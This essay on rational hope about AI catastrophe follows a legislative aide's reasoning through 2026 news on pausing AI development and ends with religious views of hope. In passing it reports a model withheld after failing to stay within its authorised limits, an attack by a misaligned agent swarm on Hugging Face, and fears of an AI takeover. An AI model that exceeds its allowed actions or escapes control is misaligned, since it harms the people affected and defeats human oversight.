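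It is unclear whether practice on small forecasts improves judgment about large ones. The skill might carry over, since the temptation to round a number up or down is much the same in both cases. Or a person might become excellent at predicting committee votes but remain poor at imagining unprecedented events.

### When to give up a hope

Aquinas's physician does nothing wrong when he stops hoping for a cure that is out of reach, and it is likewise not wrong to give up many hopes about AI. The clearest case is a hope whose deadline has passed. Suppose someone hoped that a treaty would be in force before any company trained a certain kind of system. Once a company has trained one, that person should drop the hope and look for the next thing a treaty could still prevent.

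A second case is a hope that depends on a helper who has shown they can't or won't help, when no one else could take their place. One broken promise seldom shows this, but three broken promises and a public statement that the helper no longer intends to try probably do.

Sometimes a good is still possible, but pursuing it has become a poor use of a person's time. Suppose a campaigner is working on a law that has a 5% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, an average reduction of 0.1 points. A duller project, such as a shared standard for reporting accidents, has a 30% chance of success and would cut the risk by half a point, an average reduction of 0.15 points. If her work would raise either project's chances in the same proportion, she should switch, even though it means giving up a grand hope for a modest one.

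People should also drop a hope when what they hoped for turns out to be bad, for example if a plan to make AI safe would work only by giving one government or company control over everyone else. But someone who is tired should rest rather than revise their estimate of the odds, and someone who has just read ten frightening articles should probably wait a week before deciding that anything is hopeless.

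All this works much better if the person names in advance the condition under which they would give up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is important because it comes from the head of a company that builds the technology, but it refers only to what Anthropic believes. Unless the company names the findings that would change its mind, outsiders can't tell whether the condition is close to being met, and staff could gradually pass it without noticing.

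### One observer, July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 brought more news about slowing AI down than any earlier period, and it makes a good test case. Suppose Ruth, an aide to an American state legislator, and her colleagues Martin and Paula all put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. Martin despairs and has stopped trying, while Paula presumes that someone competent is handling it.

In July Ruth hopes that by the end of 2027 a state or federal law in the US will let outside inspectors examine an AI company's safety work and hold back a dangerous model. She gives this a 10% chance, and thinks such a law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%.

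In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that AI capabilities could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

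Martin notices that the signatories went back to work the next morning and takes this as proof that nothing can change. But they had explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they wanted the government to help solve that problem. Paula is relieved that the people who know most are dealing with the risk, though they were asking for help. Ruth concludes that many insiders are willing to act but lack the power to do so alone. She leaves her 10% unchanged and writes to two of the signatories to ask which records an inspector would need to see.

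In January, Amodei dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for one and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He explained that he had opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

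Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), the second might need the government to waive antitrust rules so rivals could coordinate. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would admit evaluators too.

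Ruth takes the essay seriously because Amodei says what changed his mind, and because the change goes against his company's commercial interest, at least in the short run. She adds Altman's promise to her list. He gave no date, so she sets one at the end of the year. She also notes Amodei's worry that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. This is hard to score because he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable of" it, which would be consistent with a quiet year.

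Martin prefers the testimony of Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher whom the Associated Press quotes. Benton wrote that many of his friends at AI companies feel "trapped in a race", because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Ruth thinks Benton describes the trap accurately, and it is one of her reasons for wanting a law that would bind all the companies at once.

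At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. News followed within a day that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

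Paula thinks that settles the matter. Her confidence resembles that of a New York Times editorial, which claimed that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". A writer in Prospect objected that this leaves out the hardest part, how a society comes to recognise a danger nobody has yet experienced. Martin calls the accord theatre. Ruth had hoped specifically for a law and inspectors with the power to hold back a model, so she can see at once that the accord is not what she hoped for. If she had hoped for "government action on AI", she might have counted it as a success.

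She is more interested in the shelved model, because a company gave up a planned release after its own tests went badly. She has one example of the behaviour she wants, and she doesn't yet know how long it will last.

The wait lasted about seven weeks, in October and November. Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Martin says the company only ever meant to wait until people stopped looking, while Paula says it found the fault and fixed it. Either could be true, and the release date doesn't show which. Ruth looks for the results of the tests that the earlier model had failed, and asks whether anyone outside the company has repeated them.

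OpenAI had also kept at least part of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz called the new evaluators "somewhat embedded", and in early December he described the arrangement in *AI #197* as "at least some form" of what Altman had agreed to. Ruth marks the promise as partly kept, ahead of her deadline. She wants to know whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

Ruth's employer doubts that slowing down is possible, because China would take the lead. A writer for ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, gives some reason to think otherwise. By the writer's estimate, Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely, for instance by learning from the outputs of American models. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese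 developers would have less to learn from. The writer accepts that the US would lose part of its lead if it restricted American computing power. The estimates could be wrong, but the argument removes one reason for calling Ruth's hope impossible.

She also finds a proposal as specific as her own hope. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then shift computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that starting in January 2027 with a cap of 15% would delay by a year the point at which AI progress feeds on itself. They add that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI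 takeover, so governments should use it to build something more durable. Both work at the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario had events happening faster than they did, so Ruth treats the one-year estimate with some caution.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei also proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its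 own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research runs continued during the pause. Under the proposed law, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

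*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article at Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing. After the listing, it presented the same delay as leadership. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons. The article accepts that there was some real delay, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

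Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes several of the legal proposals but calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. This seems to me their most important disagreement.

Amodei is surely right that building AI isn't like throwing dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. But it doesn't follow that any choice open to them would make the risk small. Careful driving makes an icy mountain road less dangerous, but the road can still be too dangerous to drive at all.

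Martin reads the sceptics and feels confirmed. Paula reads the headline. Ruth compares the delay with what Amodei had said was needed. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of "an extra year or two", so by his own account it provides only a small part of the necessary time. But it is a real setback in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January. Ruth puts that on her list with a date, because a company that extended the delay would have shown much more than one that resumed on schedule.

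Tech Trenches objects that nobody can verify a delay, so she drafts a clause that would require companies to register the planned start of every very large training run with an inspector. She also quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

By early December she has raised her estimate of the chance that her hoped-for law passes from 10% to 15%. The head of a leading company now wants something like it, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are building in Washington. She goes no higher because the company head has only written an essay, and the only agreement the companies have signed is voluntary. The change lowers her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 19.8% to 19.7%, and the other good and bad news of these months roughly cancels out, so she still says 20%. If no such bill has left committee by the end of June 2027,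 she will give up on the law and work on rules for the AI systems that her own state buys.

Martin and Paula also say 20% in December, and neither has done anything since July. Martin may turn out to be right that the law will fail, which Ruth thinks is 85% likely. His mistake is treating failure as settled, so that none of the news could give him a reason to help.

### Hope that does not calculate

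Some religious writers would say that hope does not depend on this arithmetic. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on human life in an age of AI. Thompson (2026), in an article also called *Magnifica Humanitas*, notes that the encyclical contains no numbers or extrapolated graphs. He argues that optimism and pessimism depend on quantities, whereas "hope does not calculate". Hope sets out a vision of a different society and calls on people to live as if that vision were already real. The Pope's model is the Magnificat, the song in which Mary praises God for casting down the mighty and filling the hungry, while the mighty were still in power.

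Thompson admits that the letter is unrealistic about what is likely to happen next and that we may need to make calculations. He also sees its lack of realism as a strength, because the letter presents values very different from those that now prevail. The Pope's worries include the convenience of AI-powered warfare, and commercial and political indifference to the social harm caused by changes in work.

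A secular reader can keep much of this. People can't work out which future to want from probabilities alone. Even with a 95% chance of survival, a few people could end up owning everything while the rest have no say, and someone who only discussed the 95% might not notice. Living as if the better future had arrived is also good advice about how to treat people, since nobody needs favourable odds to deal fairly with a colleague. But it is terrible advice about safety, because an engineer who behaved as if her AI system were already trustworthy would skip the tests that might show it wasn't.

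The secular reader can't keep the guarantee, so someone who hopes in regulators, researchers and companies "despite any calculation", as Thompson puts it, is presuming.

Samuel Wells, the vicar of St Martin-in-the-Fields in London, sorts responses to AI into three stories in The Christian Century's *Faith, hope, love, and AI*. People who fear a takeover by machines need hope, he says, people who want technology to free them from every human limit need faith, and people who want AI with safeguards are right but also need love. He offers the fearful the hope that AI won't eliminate God, even if a takeover happens. He says humanity will die out eventually, through catastrophe or its own folly, and we can't know whether AI will be the cause.

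This hope is compatible with any estimate of the risk, because it concerns something else. It is close to Aquinas's theological virtue, and a reader without Wells's faith has no use for it as it stands. Wells also leaves less room than Aquinas for hope in other people, since he says human beings will never create a good outcome to their own story. But he doesn't use God as an excuse for doing nothing, and he calls safeguards on AI wise and necessary. He judges a new technology by whether it strengthens or weakens people's relationships. That test makes sense without theology, and it would cover harms that a measure of extinction risk leaves out.

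Margaret Hu's "working hope" is the easiest of the three to borrow. In *Hope in the Age of AI*, she asks readers to look clearly at the threat before they hope for anything, and to resist the impulse "to ignore it or despair". She comes close to naming both of Aquinas's vices, though she doesn't use his terms. Her examples of hope at work are public interest technology, a movement that trains people in both technology and policy, and the network of more than 50 colleges and universities that supports it.

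Hu's evidence of hope is mostly activity, such as new programmes, appointments and grants. Ruth would also ask whether anyone the network trained has yet changed what an AI company did.
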